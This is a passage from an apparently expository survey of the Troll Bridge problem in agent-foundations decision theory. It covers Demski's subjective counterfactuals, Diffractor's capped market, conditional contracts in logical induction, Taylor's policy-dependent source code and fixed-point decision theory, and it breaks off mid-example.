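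Several parts of this argument are incomplete or depend on favorable conditions.

- Diffractor has not proved the step about bankrolls. A standard result, known as gambler's ruin, says that someone who keeps playing a losing game eventually goes broke. The argument needs a related claim, that a player in a losing game against a much richer opponent will almost certainly never catch up. Diffractor is extremely confident that this is true.
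- News about the bridge must arrive without a bias toward explosions. If proofs of explosions appeared promptly and proofs of safe crossings only rarely, the enforcer could run out of money while it was winning. Letting the agent observe each payoff immediately would avoid this.
- Someone has to choose the enforcer's starting wealth and the day on which it begins to trade.
- The calculation treats the agent's pseudorandom exploration as truly random, and assumes that the market knows nothing about a payoff until it is revealed.

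The capped market is also not strictly a logical inductor. Its prices approach 1 after a proof, but so slowly that an uncapped trader could exploit them by placing rapidly growing bets on proved statements. Diffractor argues that all the theorems in *Logical Induction* still hold, because most of the traders in their proofs already keep their orders small compared with their wealth, and the others still work when limited to trading one share a day.

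A stronger objection is that the designer has put the right answer into the market. The enforcer bets on crossing because Diffractor knows that crossing is safe. If the bridge always exploded, the enforcer would lose about half a dollar on every share and go broke, so it couldn't mislead the agent forever. But the construction doesn't specify which actions should get an enforcer when the designer doesn't know the right answer. Diffractor calls the solution a hack and expects that a proper one won't need exploration.

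Still, if the missing step holds, the result changes the outcome of Demski's first test for Troll Bridge, which is whether the agent fails from every set of starting beliefs. An agent that uses the capped market would cross from some of them.

### Should an agent pay less attention to proofs?

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* accepts that reasoning "with some looseness" about logic can block the Troll Bridge proof, but calls the approach "worryingly unprincipled". A tighter connection between proofs and beliefs is normally an improvement. In the example with the cap, the seller loses almost $6 in three days by betting against a proved statement. Demski considers such losses pure waste, even when they are small, and knows of no principle about belief that would justify them. Yet removing the waste makes the agent refuse to cross the bridge, which is much worse. Recommending looseness only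 where it helps makes an exception for one awkward case.

One reply is that even an agent designed to follow every proof exactly can't be sure that it will, because something might go wrong at random. This uncertainty could weaken the step from "provable" to "believed" without a deliberate exception. But as the line about exploration shows, the chance of ignoring the proof has to be large enough to matter after dividing by the probability of crossing, and a well-built agent would make that chance very small.

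Demski would welcome a principled reason for looseness, but instead looks for a solution in which the agent fully accepts the proof and crosses anyway.

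## Counterfactual beliefs that do not follow from proofs

At Troll Bridge, the proof lowers the agent's estimate of how good crossing would be because the agent calculates that estimate from its probabilities. Sam Eisenstat concluded that an agent should have beliefs, separate from these probabilities, about what each action would cause, as in causal decision theory. Abram Demski was skeptical for a long time because such an agent would seem to need the correct counterfactuals, and nobody could say what those are for a program that will do something else.

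Demski eventually realized that Eisenstat wasn't relying on correct counterfactuals. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* explains this by comparing counterfactuals to probabilities. The probability axioms require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but how likely rain is depends on each person's evidence and starting opinions. Anyone who had insisted on first finding the correct probability of everything would have had trouble discovering the axioms. Similarly, on the subjective theory of counterfactuals, beliefs about what would happen have to satisfy a few rules of coherence, but two rational agents can disagree within those rules.

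### The line of the proof that fails

The proof for the agent that uses probabilities fails at the line about expected utility. According to that line, once PA has proved that crossing yields −10, the agent can't rate crossing above staying, so it could cross only because P(cross) was 0, which is the case the troll punishes.

Suppose the agent has a counterfactual expectation for each action and takes the action with the higher one. It still gives probability 0 to "I cross and get 10", but this no longer settles how it rates crossing, because PA's proof of a material conditional doesn't have to change C(10 | cross). The agent may have crossed because it believed that crossing would bring 10, with P(cross) above 0. In that case the troll leaves the bridge alone, and the argument lacks the premise that Löb's theorem needs.

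The minimal rule, that C(o | a) and a together imply o, still limits what the agent can believe. If C(10 | cross), read as a claim that is true or false, is true and the agent crosses, then the agent gets 10. But the agent gives probability 0 to crossing and getting 10, so its probabilities for C(10 | cross) and for crossing can add up to at most 1. With payoffs of 10 and −10, the agent prefers crossing only if it thinks C(10 | cross) is more than 50% likely, so it must think it is less than 50% likely to cross. That is odd for an agent about to cross, but as long as PA can't rule it out, the proof fails. If PA could prove that the agent always expects to cross before it crosses, the Löbian proof would work again. Demski leaves open which further rules about counterfactuals would bring the problem back.

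One commenter was alarmed that an agent could prove that crossing yields −10 and still cross expecting something better, and doubted that its counterfactuals would be reliable elsewhere. Demski replied that the proposal does make this sacrifice, and that every solution needs some version of it, because an agent whose expectations follow every logical implication won't cross. On Demski's view, counterfactuals have to match what the agent sees when it takes the action, but not what it can deduce from supposing the action.

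On the opposing view, which Demski calls the inferential theory, an agent should reason about an action as if it had just learned that it takes that action. The evidential and proof-based agents both do this, so they can combine "if I cross, the bridge blows up" with "I cross" and conclude that the bridge blows up. Demski therefore expects almost any version of the inferential theory to get Troll Bridge wrong.

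### Permissive and restrictive versions

The minimal rule allows much freedom. Demski uses the name "permissive counterfactual decision theory" for a theory that adds little or nothing to this rule. Any rules it does add must be weak enough that an agent can rationally take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent takes whichever action looks counterfactually best. It needs no chicken rule because its counterfactuals remain defined for actions it is certain not to take.

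The permissive theory also lets the agent experiment only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. It doesn't have to explore at random, which would eventually lead it to press a button that destroys the world. Demski hopes to prove that such an agent learns the true consequences of its actions. The proof would need to assume that the agent isn't too afraid of irreversible disasters, that it gets enough feedback about its utility, and probably that the environment contains no problems like Newcomb's, where the causal and conditional expectations differ.

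Eisenstat favored something like the permissive theory for some time. Demski thinks the theory is wrong, mainly because of the Dutch book argument against agents whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Eisenstat later accepted that argument.

The alternative, restrictive counterfactual decision theory, adds enough rules to make the two kinds of expectation converge as the agent gains experience, at least where it gets good feedback. But the agent doesn't calculate either one from the other, and they don't have to be equal at every moment. In particular, a proof that an action leads to a bad outcome must not automatically lower the action's counterfactual expectation.

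Demski shows by example that an agent can have counterfactual expectations that do not follow from proofs without a bookie being able to exploit it. The agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If PA proved that crossing yields −10, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent would therefore cross, and the troll would have no reason to blow up the bridge. So the Löbian argument fails, and the agent never finds such a proof. Its conditional expectation for crossing can then also be 10. The two expectations would differ only if PA proved that crossing yields −10, which never happens, so a bookie has no difference to exploit.

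The example shows that the two requirements are compatible in one case, but Demski chose the agent's expectations by hand. A general theory would have to explain what makes the requirements compatible.

### Two groups of traders in Newcomb's problem

Demski uses a repeated version of Newcomb's problem to show why the minimal rule may not be enough for this. In each round, a small box contains $1. A big box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to take only the big box, and nothing otherwise. The agent's beliefs are prices in a logical inductor, including the prices of contracts on what each action would pay. Let q be the probability that the agent takes only the big box.

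The causal traders believe the agent's choice can't affect what is in the boxes, so they expect 10q from taking only the big box and 1 + 10q from taking both. The logical traders believe the prediction matches whatever the agent chooses, so they expect 10 from taking only the big box and 1 from taking both.

| | Take only the big box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal traders, q = 1 | $10 | $11 |
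| Causal traders, q = 0.5 | $5 | $6 |
| Causal traders, q = 0 | $0 | $1 |
| Logical traders, any q | $10 | $1 |

If the agent's choice is predictable, the two groups agree about the payoff of the action it will take and disagree only about the payoff of the other action. An agent that mostly believes the causal traders takes both boxes and gets $1, as both groups expected, so the result favors neither group.

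But suppose the two options look about equally good once the agent counts the value of experimenting, so that q is 0.5. The groups now disagree about both actions, and the logical traders will be right about whichever action the agent takes, so it seems they should make money.

To see why they may not, suppose the causal traders have most of the money and set the prices at $5 for a contract on the big box alone and $6 for a contract on both boxes. A logical trader buys one big-box contract and sells one contract on both boxes.

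- If the agent takes only the big box, it gets $10. The first contract is now worth $10, so the trader gains $5. But the causal traders have learned that the big box was full, so they now think that taking both would have paid $11. The price of the second contract rises to $11, and the trader, who sold it for $6, loses $5.
- If the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1, and the trader gains $5 on the second contract. The causal traders have learned that the big box was empty, so the price of the first contract falls to $0, and the trader loses $5 on it.

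Either way, the trader's loss on the action the agent didn't take cancels its gain on the action the agent took. If the trader's own orders move the prices toward its beliefs, it pays more than $5 and receives less than $6, so it loses money overall. Nobody observes what the other action would have paid, so the causal traders may never have to correct their price.

If the bets were conditional instead, the bet on the action the agent didn't take would be refunded, and the logical trader would keep its $5. Demski therefore considers replacing counterfactual claims with a kind of conditional contract, which the next section covers.

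It isn't certain that the causal traders can keep control of the market. Demski tried and failed to show that they would lose it, but that doesn't prove they would keep it. The commenter Bunthut described a market in which the price for the untaken action stays constant, so the logical traders keep what they win on the action the agent takes. Demski answered that the causal traders learn from the agent's choice and change their price. Bunthut then pointed out that the market price also depends on how sharply each trader's orders respond to it, and that if orders hardly vary over some range of prices, many market prices are possible. Two traders with the same beliefs can therefore affect the market differently.

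Eisenstat at one point defended the causal traders' beliefs as reasonable. An agent that holds these beliefs would take the big box alone only as an experiment, never for that round's payoff. It could suppose that the predictor rewards experiments but would leave the big box empty if the agent took it alone for the payoff. No experiment could refute that supposition.

Demski accepts that learning is impossible in such a world, but doesn't think this justifies a rule that lets the causal traders dominate forever. An agent should be able to learn what the five and the ten are worth by trying both, and the same rule could prevent that. Demski also considers it irrational to keep believing that taking only the big box pays less when the agent's whole history shows that it pays more.

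### Where do the counterfactual beliefs come from?

Bunthut asked Demski how an agent should arrive at its counterfactual beliefs. An agent that is unshakably certain that crossing is worth 10 does well at Troll Bridge, but this belief simply assumes the answer. Bunthut wanted a method that makes the decision depend on what the agent otherwise thinks about the consistency of PA.

Demski's answer is that experience should correct the beliefs. If the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations keep disagreeing, it has a reason to test them. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that crossing is safe, and that one crossing would settle the question for all later bridges. With the same payoffs as before, a test at the first of n bridges is worth

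0.01 × 10n − 0.99 × 10.

This is positive if n is at least 100, so even a pessimistic agent should test the bridge if it expects to meet enough such bridges. The calculation assumes that the agent survives the explosion and cares about later rounds as much as the current one. Demski makes similar assumptions and claims only that a sufficiently patient agent that isn't worried about traps would keep testing.

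Bunthut replies by describing an agent that believes crossing yields −10 and sticks to that belief. It never crosses, so it never gets evidence against the belief. Bunthut adds that the belief is correct, because the bridge would blow up if this agent crossed. The proposal therefore seems to work by putting the right conclusion into the agent's starting beliefs. A similar objection applies to Diffractor's enforcer, the wealthy trader that bets on safe crossings because its designer knows they are safe. Demski doesn't think an agent would be deluded to start out expecting 10 from crossing, since every crossing would confirm it. But Demski also wants agents that reliably learn this from repeated experience, and has not yet constructed one.

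### A troll aimed at another system

Bunthut's other objection is that the troll doesn't have to target PA. Let X be the system that produces the agent's counterfactual beliefs, and suppose the agent acts on what X proves. Separating X from PA works against the original troll, because a contradiction in X doesn't make PA inconsistent. But a new troll could blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent, and the proof would then take place inside X.

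1. Suppose X proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if X also proves that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. As in the original proof, X is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if X proves that crossing yields −10, it does, and by Löb's theorem X proves it.

The agent stays off the bridge for the same reason as before. This requires X to reason much as PA does, which Bunthut thinks is reasonable to expect. If we suppose that something happened, we normally also accept what follows from it. Even a system that doesn't use formal proofs might learn something very similar to logic, and a troll could then target whatever is equivalent to an inconsistency in that system.

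Demski replied that the argument fails if X is weak enough, and that the plan is to make it very weak, because counterfactuals about a program's untaken actions may have to violate logic and so few logical rules should apply to them. Bunthut had anticipated this reply, arguing that if X avoids the problem by leaving out an inference that PA allows, then leaving it out is the solution, and the agent could use a logic without that inference for everything.

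A reason to keep two systems, though, is that the agent may need a strong logic to predict its environment, for example to prove that another program will cooperate. Demski wants the agent to respect logic in most of its thinking and to reduce the influence of logic only on its choice of action.

Demski still agreed that the concern is serious. A version of logical induction that contains no logic doesn't appear to have a Troll Bridge problem, but it would become vulnerable if it came to believe strongly in something like PA. Demski's own proposal could also fail if the wrong traders start with most of the money. The proposal defines a rational agent broadly enough to permit crossing, but doesn't require it. Demski says that if the reasoning behind the Troll Bridge proof is irrational, it should be possible to state a rule that excludes that reasoning, but has no such rule to propose.

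Given this concession, the subjective theory's result is fairly modest. The theory shows how an agent can accept every proof and still cross without being incoherent, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with an agent that stays.

Bunthut argued that this is also a problem for learning. If nobody can identify a bad inference in the Troll Bridge argument, a system that learns to make good inferences should learn to accept the argument. Demski suggested that the bad inference is the step from "not both a and o" to "C(o | a) has probability 0". Bunthut thought this only restated the proposal, because the argument with the troll aimed at X uses counterfactual conditionals throughout and never includes that step.

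Demski and Bunthut both have a point. Demski has identified a step that the original argument depends on and that the minimal rule doesn't support. But a theory of counterfactuals has to allow some inferences, or an agent couldn't use it to conclude anything about actions it hasn't tried, and Bunthut's troll targets whatever inferences the theory allows.

### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor would rather avoid impossible suppositions. Taylor's example is a robot that chooses action X over action Y and later runs its own source code, A, which returns X. The robot remembers thinking that it could have done Y. If this thought means that there is a possible world where A returns Y, that world is incoherent. Taylor offers two other ways to understand the thought.

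The first is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before it acted, the robot didn't know what it would do, so it could treat both actions as possible and compare what each one implied. Once it has run its code, every material conditional that begins "if the robot did Y" is vacuously true, but the robot no longer needs these conditionals because it has already chosen.

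Like Demski's view, this one holds that counterfactuals are not facts about the world, but Taylor's agent works them out by inference. It is essentially the proof-based agent, or one that uses conditional probabilities, so it has the same problem with spurious proofs. Taylor agrees that it probably needs the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is then a problem for it. The view also makes it hard to judge another agent's choice, because an observer who already knows what the agent will do sees only one possible action.

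Taylor's second alternative, which Taylor preferred at the time, is policy-dependent source code. A policy is a complete rule for which action to take after any observations, and one program can't produce two different policies. So if the robot had done Y, its source code would have been some other program, B, instead of A, and the robot would have seen B when it looked. This supposition is coherent because it doesn't require any program to return something it doesn't actually return. A proof that A returns X does not rule out Y, because the robot would not have been running A. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary.

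The drawback is that what the robot sees when it reads its code depends on its whole policy, including actions it has not yet taken. The supposition also implies that the programmers wrote something different in the past, and it leaves open which program B is. One commenter suggested a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation, and Taylor accepted this as one way to fill in the theory.

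Demski worried that a world with different source code might differ from ours in other ways that matter. Suppose an agent has repeatedly chosen between left and right, and left has always paid 10. A program that goes right after this history must be unusual, and the worlds where someone would write it may be unusual too. In some of those worlds, going right might pay 100. The agent might then go right in order to be the program in such a world, even though left is better in the world it knows.

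Taylor replied that it is stranger to imagine that a program designed to maximize a certain utility chooses the worse option than that it was designed differently. Taylor also acknowledged that the problem resembles the Smoking Lesion and that the theory was not yet worked out. The theory's answer to Troll Bridge depends on the choice of B. A program with a special instruction to cross this bridge might count as crossing for a dumb reason, and a troll could punish it.

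Compared with the subjective theory, policy-dependent source code gives the agent a coherent situation that it can reason about with ordinary logic. But the freedom in the subjective theory is now in the choice of alternative program, for which the agent still needs a rule.

### Work since 2021

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* listed many mathematical questions for others to take up, such as which rules would make the two kinds of expectation converge. A commenter later asked whether anyone had seriously tried to answer them, and got no reply. Another outlined a theory that was supposed to handle Troll Bridge and let an agent cooperate with copies of itself, but hadn't fully formalized it and had no account of how the agent would learn.

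Theories related to updateless decision theory have the same gap, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory. *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, a discussion from early 2026, quotes them acknowledging that how to specify the counterfactuals is an "open problem".

In *Understanding Trust*, the closest later work, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent would choose to leave its future decision procedure alone if it could change it. This bears on the 2021 proposal because Demski had hoped to show that restrictive agents would have less reason to modify themselves than permissive ones. For example, a permissive agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem should want to change how it decides.

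Demski and colleagues study updateless agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on their policy prescribing it. Such an agent knows that it will follow this procedure, but not which actions the procedure will select, so the condition needn't contradict anything it knows. Their main theorem shows that, under several assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. Another, which they describe as rather strong, is that the agent expects its later choices to be about as good as if it already knew what they were.

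The theorem doesn't use separate counterfactual beliefs, and the paper doesn't discuss Troll Bridge. The theorem also assumes a fair environment, which the paper explains informally as one that doesn't punish agents for the details of how they think. The troll does punish agents for this, since it lets an agent cross for one reason and blows it up for another. The paper notes Stuart Armstrong's observation that probabilistic reasoning avoids the obstacle Löb's theorem creates for agents that must prove their successors trustworthy. But probabilistic reasoning doesn't make an agent safe from Troll Bridge, where the Löbian argument still uses ordinary proofs.

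The paper comes closest to counterfactuals when it considers agents that haven't worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. It starts from logical induction and adds Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian Logical Induction", which adjusts a market's beliefs about very long statements so that each day's change in prices is an ordinary update on evidence. The agent must also have sensible beliefs about what follows if its policy gives a certain action in a certain belief state. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more coherence rules would provide these beliefs, but have not proved it.

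## Conditional contracts that a proof does not reprice

Conditional bets would let the logical traders profit in the repeated version of Newcomb's problem, because the seller refunds any bet conditional on an action the agent doesn't take. But the prices of ordinary conditional bets respond to proofs, which keeps the agent from crossing at Troll Bridge. Abram Demski therefore wanted a bet that has the refund but whose price doesn't respond to such proofs.

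*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* poses the challenge of designing a conditional contract that a proof does not reprice, and Demski suggested a construction in the comments. Demski thought someone had once worked out a similar bet for logical induction, but couldn't reconstruct it in conversation with Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. Demski also suspected that the bet would have responded to proofs anyway.

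### One item in place of two shares

A trader can build an ordinary bet on o conditional on a by buying one share of "a and o" and p shares of "not a". Demski's conditional contract has the same two parts, but the market sells it only as a single item with its own price, p. In the table, c is the total cost of the two parts bought separately.

| What happens | Buyer of the contract | Seller of the contract | Buyer of the separate shares | Seller of the separate shares |
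|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and o | gains 1 − p | loses 1 − p | gains 1 − c | loses 1 − c |
| a and not-o | loses p | gains p | loses c | gains c |
| not a | 0 | 0 | gains p − c | loses p − c |

If the prices are consistent, c equals p and the two bets are the same. The bets differ when the price of one share changes and the contract's price does not.

The term "conditional contract" predates Demski's version. It appears in Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), where a commenter explains that traders can build such contracts from the usual shares, so their price is the ordinary conditional probability. Demski's version drops that formula even where it gives a definite answer. Demski describes this as more radical than the approach usual among philosophers, who depart from the formula only when the condition has probability 0.

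### The contract at the bridge

In one version of Troll Bridge, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses with P(cross) = 0. The agent keeps its chicken rule but otherwise rates actions by contract prices instead of conditional probabilities. A contract on "+10 if I cross" costs 0.90 and one on "−10 if I cross" costs 0.10. Crossing is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and staying is worth 0.

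Suppose the agent's probability of crossing is 0.8, and a proof of cross → −10 appears. If the contract behaves as Demski intends, the prices change as follows.

| | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "cross and +10" | 0.72 | 0 |
| Share of "cross → −10" | 0.28 | 1 |
| Probability of +10 conditional on crossing | 0.90 | 0 |
| Contract on "+10 if I cross" | 0.90 | 0.90 |

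The price of a "cross and +10" share falls to 0 because the proof makes the share worthless whatever the agent does, so anyone who sells it for 0.72 keeps the money. Selling the conditional contract is less attractive, because the seller gains 0.90 only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. If the agent stays, the seller returns the whole price. A trader who tries to correct the contract's price can therefore profit only if the bridge blows up, and Demski points out that this doesn't happen at Troll Bridge.

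Using contracts that a proof does not reprice is meant to break the Löbian proof at the step that identifies why the agent would cross despite a proof that crossing yields −10. With conditional probabilities, the chicken rule was the only possible reason. With these contracts, crossing can still be worth 8, so the agent may have crossed for that reason, with P(cross) above 0. The troll would then leave the bridge alone, so it doesn't follow in PA that the bridge blows up.

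In that case, no such proof exists if PA is sound, as in Demski's example of an agent with separate counterfactual beliefs. The situation in the table's last column then doesn't arise, and the contract and the conditional probability can both stay at 0.90.

The capped market in Diffractor's *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) blocks the same step in a different way. Diffractor told a reader that the agent in that market would disbelieve any proof of an explosion it saw, whereas Demski's agent would give "cross → −10" probability 1 and still pay 0.90 for the contract.

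A troll could instead punish anyone whose contract prices differ from their conditional probabilities. But evidential agents don't cross anyway, so Demski thinks no agent could cross with this troll.

### A seller who can't lose

Demski's argument is about what a seller can gain, but the budget rule in the standard logical induction algorithm limits only what a trader can lose. Neither Demski nor Diffractor applies that rule to inseparable contracts, but we can infer what it would do.

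Suppose one trader has $9 and wants to buy as many contracts on "+10 if I cross" as possible, and another has $1 and wants to sell as many as possible. As with ordinary shares, the price before any proof is 0.90, the buyer's fraction of the total money, and the buyer gets ten contracts.

Once the proof is on the list of theorems, no plausible world remains in which the agent crosses safely. The seller now either gains p per contract or breaks even, so the budget rule no longer limits how many contracts it can offer. If it offers a million, the buyer's $9 can pay for them all only if the price falls to 0.000009, which makes the contract almost worthless, like the separate share.

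The seller may earn nothing from this. If the agent stays, the seller refunds a million contracts but still has its $1, so it can do the same at the next bridge.

Making the two parts inseparable is not enough under the market's standard algorithm, because PA can prove facts about that algorithm in advance. It can presumably prove that if a proof of the explosion appears in time, the contract's price collapses and the agent doesn't choose to cross. Any crossing then comes from the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the Löbian argument works again.

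### What an unexploitable market permits

The logical induction criterion doesn't require this collapse, because it forbids only unlimited profit at limited risk. Suppose that staying is worth 9 and the contract prices imply that crossing is worth 8, so the agent always stays. Suppose also that PA proves each day that crossing would be a disaster, and that each day's action becomes known by the next day. A trader that sells one contract a day for 0.90 has to refund every one, because the agent never crosses. It never has more than one contract open, so it can never be more than 0.90 ahead.

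The standard algorithm is stricter because it sets prices before the agent acts. It looks for prices that leave the traders as a group with almost no profit in any plausible world. Until the agent acts, a world where it crosses and the bridge blows up is still plausible. In that world, traders who sold a million contracts at 0.90 would make $900,000, so the algorithm lowers the price.

How soon the market learns the action also matters. The original definition of exploitation values a trader's holdings in every world that the proofs haven't excluded. If news of the agent's actions arrived with ever longer delays, the seller's open contracts would pile up, and their value would grow without bound in the world where the agent crossed every time. Demski prefers to count only the money a trader gets from selling its holdings at each day's prices, and reports an unpublished proof that the two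 definitions agree for the standard algorithm and a larger class of reasonable algorithms.

The criterion does restrict the contract when the agent might cross. The contract's owner can't separate its two parts, but anyone can buy ordinary shares of "not cross". At the prices in the table, a trader who has the proof can sell the contract for $0.90 and buy 0.9 shares of "not cross" for 0.9 × $0.20 = $0.18. If the agent stays, the shares pay $0.90, which covers the refund. If the agent crosses, the proof guarantees an explosion and the trader owes nothing. The trader keeps $0.72 in both cases.

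This profit is the contract's price times the probability of crossing. A market that offered this profit at bridge after bridge would be exploitable, so the contract can stay at 0.90 after such proofs only if there are few of them or if crossing soon becomes very unlikely. Under the standard budget rule, traders could also place this pair of orders without limit, which would push either the contract's price or the probability of crossing toward 0. The second result is no better for the agent, because if that probability reached 0, the chicken rule would make the agent cross and the troll would blow up the bridge.

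Inseparability therefore doesn't protect the contract from the Dutch book argument against agents whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski could again answer that if the agent would cross anyway, nobody will ever have the proof that this trade requires. The Löbian argument also applies to one day at a time, and the criterion doesn't determine the price on any single day. The criterion allows the price Demski needs, but a designer has to find an algorithm that produces it.

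### Capping the sellers or taking deposits

Under Diffractor's cap on order size, the seller with $1 could sell only one contract, and the buyer with $9 could hold the price at 0.90. A capped trader with a proof about ordinary shares soon grows rich enough to move the price anyway, but a trader who only sells contracts stays at $1 until an explosion occurs.

With a cap in place, Diffractor's enforcer can probably keep the agent crossing with conditional bets made from ordinary shares, but all prices in Diffractor's market respond slowly to proofs. With separate contracts, the cap could apply to those contracts alone. Ordinary shares would still respond to every proof at once, so the agent would respect logic, as Demski wants.

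The trade with "not cross" shares would still be dangerous. If the prices in the table did not change, a trader who started with $1, sold one contract per dollar and bought the matching shares would have more than $5 after three bridges, even if the agent stayed every time.

Another way to limit sellers is to require a deposit. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski compares the usual budget rule to a bookie who accepts a bet without seeing any money because he knows the gambler will be able to pay. Bunthut objects that if the logic is inconsistent, the market maker, the part of the algorithm that sets prices, will go bankrupt.

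The seller of a million contracts started with $1 and collected $9, but it would owe $1,000,000 if the agent crossed safely despite the proof. The Löbian proof has to rule out this same case.

Suppose instead that sellers had to deposit 1 − p per contract until it was known whether the agent had crossed. The seller would then get no extra credit from the proof, and with the same two traders the price would stay at 0.90. Demski grants that a market maker shouldn't realistically expect every trader to be able to pay, but keeps the lenient rule because it lets traders profit from contradictory prices and so correct them. A market could apply the lenient rule to ordinary shares and require deposits only for contracts, though neither Demski nor Bunthut proposes this. Such a market would need its own proof that traders can't exploit it.

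### The chicken rule and prices that nobody tests

Demski expects that an agent using contracts would still need the chicken rule. A contract on an action the agent is certain it won't take could have any price, because it is always refunded. Demski doesn't see how to fix this without losing the refund that lets the logical traders profit in Newcomb's problem.

Demski doesn't think keeping the rule is fatal at Troll Bridge, because the contracts give the agent a second reason to cross, and the troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason.

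A related problem affects actions that the agent could take but doesn't. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a rich trader in the five-and-ten problem who uses conditional bets to keep the five looking better than the ten. Because the agent takes the five, the trader's bets on the ten are refunded and the trader loses nothing.

With ordinary shares, a proof that the ten pays $10 can keep the agent from undervaluing it, because the price of the conditional bet has to follow the proof. This correction is lost if the contract's price doesn't have to follow proofs. Suppose the rich trader holds the price of "$10 if I take the ten" at 0.10, so that the ten looks worth $1. A trader who has the proof can buy the contract, but the agent still takes the five, and the buyer gets only a refund. So the same feature that lets the agent cross the bridge can also make it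 take the five. Neither a cap nor a deposit distinguishes the proof that should change the price from the one that shouldn't.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested giving enough money to traders who bet that the agent might take each action, so that the market always considers every action possible. The reply was that the rich trader would still lose nothing. That trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten, even if the market always considers it possible.

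Random exploration would settle some of the contracts, but the agent may learn a bad policy from them. In an example of Garrabrant's, the agent gets a larger reward if the market predicts that it will take the five. Suppose the agent gets the value of the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability the market gave to its taking the five. Exploring doesn't change that probability, because the market can't predict when the agent will explore. The ten therefore pays $5 more in every round than the five would have. The contract prices come to reflect this difference, so the agent learns to take the ten. It earns about $10 a round, although an agent that reliably took the five would earn about $105.

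### Who has the money

Even if the contracts work as intended, the agent may not cross. If the buyer has $1 and the seller has $9 instead, with ordinary budgets and no proof, "+10 if I cross" costs 0.10. Crossing is then worth −8, so the agent stays. Every contract is refunded, so neither trader loses money and nothing corrects the price. A price of 0, which values crossing at −10, can persist in the same way.

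With these payoffs, the agent crosses only if the contract costs more than 0.50, which means that the buyers must have more than half the money. If they do, every safe crossing makes them richer. If they don't, the agent may never find out that they were right, unless it is patient enough to cross as an experiment. Demski concedes that the wrong distribution of wealth could make the agent refuse again. (The next section takes up the general problem of beliefs that make themselves true.)

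Traders can also bring in money they earned elsewhere. Demski wants the market to learn, in many cases, that a proof of a → o makes the contract on o a very good bet. Demski hopes the market could still make an exception for the bridge, as long as crossing never actually leads to a bad outcome.

But a trader who relies on every proof would make money on ordinary decisions, where the proofs are right. Suppose it arrives at the bridge with $20 of these profits and joins the seller who has $1, against a buyer with $9. If a proof of an explosion appeared, the price would fall to 9/30 = 0.30 even with full deposits, and the agent would stay. The trader would then get a refund, so it wouldn't lose money for trusting the proof and wouldn't learn that the bridge was an exception. Demski doesn't discuss this case. To avoid it, traders who know about the exception would need enough money before the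 proof appears, perhaps from earlier safe crossings.

Demski admits that tying the two parts together "sounds like a huge hack" and offers no theorem about it. A formal version would need rules for budgets and for trading the related shares. It would also have to show that PA can't prove that the contract's price collapses whenever a proof of the explosion appears. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* leaves open how well such an agent would learn and how it would handle other problems, such as the blackmail of the stock-trading program. Nobody appears to have published a formal version since 2021.

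## When the price decides the action: fixed points

An agent that acts on prices can make those prices right or wrong. At Troll Bridge, the price of a contract on "+10 if I cross" decides whether the agent crosses. What happens to the bridge settles the contract if the agent crosses, and the seller refunds the price if it stays.

Suppose the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses, unless the agent crosses because it expects crossing to be better than staying. As before, the agent crosses if the contract's price, x, is above 0.50.

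- If x is 0.80, the agent crosses, the bridge holds and each contract pays $1. Buyers gain 20 cents a contract, so they bid the price up until it reaches 1. The agent then expects 10 from crossing and gets 10.
- If x is 0, the agent expects −10 from crossing, so it stays and the price doesn't move.

Both 1 and 0 are fixed points, meaning prices that remain right given their own effects. Any other price up to 0.50 can also persist, because the agent stays and nobody tests the price. The agent therefore can't decide whether to cross just by requiring the price to be consistent with its effects.

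The pessimist is right that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as Bunthut noted about a similar agent. The optimist is also right about itself, and it earns 10 at every bridge while the pessimist earns nothing.

### Choosing the best fixed point

One response is to let the agent choose which fixed point to believe. The forum post *FixDT* describes this idea, which Scott Garrabrant named fixed-point decision theory. The agent has a map from any probabilities it might adopt to the probabilities that would then be correct. Among the probabilities that the map leaves unchanged, it adopts the ones with the highest expected utility. The post's example is the railway platform in Harry Potter that you can reach only if you believe you can walk through the wall. At the bridge, the agent would adopt a price of 1 and cross.

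This theory needs no separate step for choosing actions. A robot's motor could turn on when the robot is confident enough that the motor will turn on. But the robot has to know that its motor works this way, and *FixDT* expresses doubt that the robot can always learn this from experience.

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about how the right price depends on x. Under the true one, the price is 1 if x is above 0.50 and 0 otherwise, while under the false one it is x/2. If the agent gives the false hypothesis 80% of the weight, its combined map returns 0.2 + 0.4x when x is above 0.50, which is less than x, and 0.4x otherwise. The only fixed point left is 0, so the agent stays. Both hypotheses predict a price of 0 there, so nothing the agent observes at that point can count against the false one.

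Fixed points also differ in how well they survive correction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Its readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. At a forecast of p, the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

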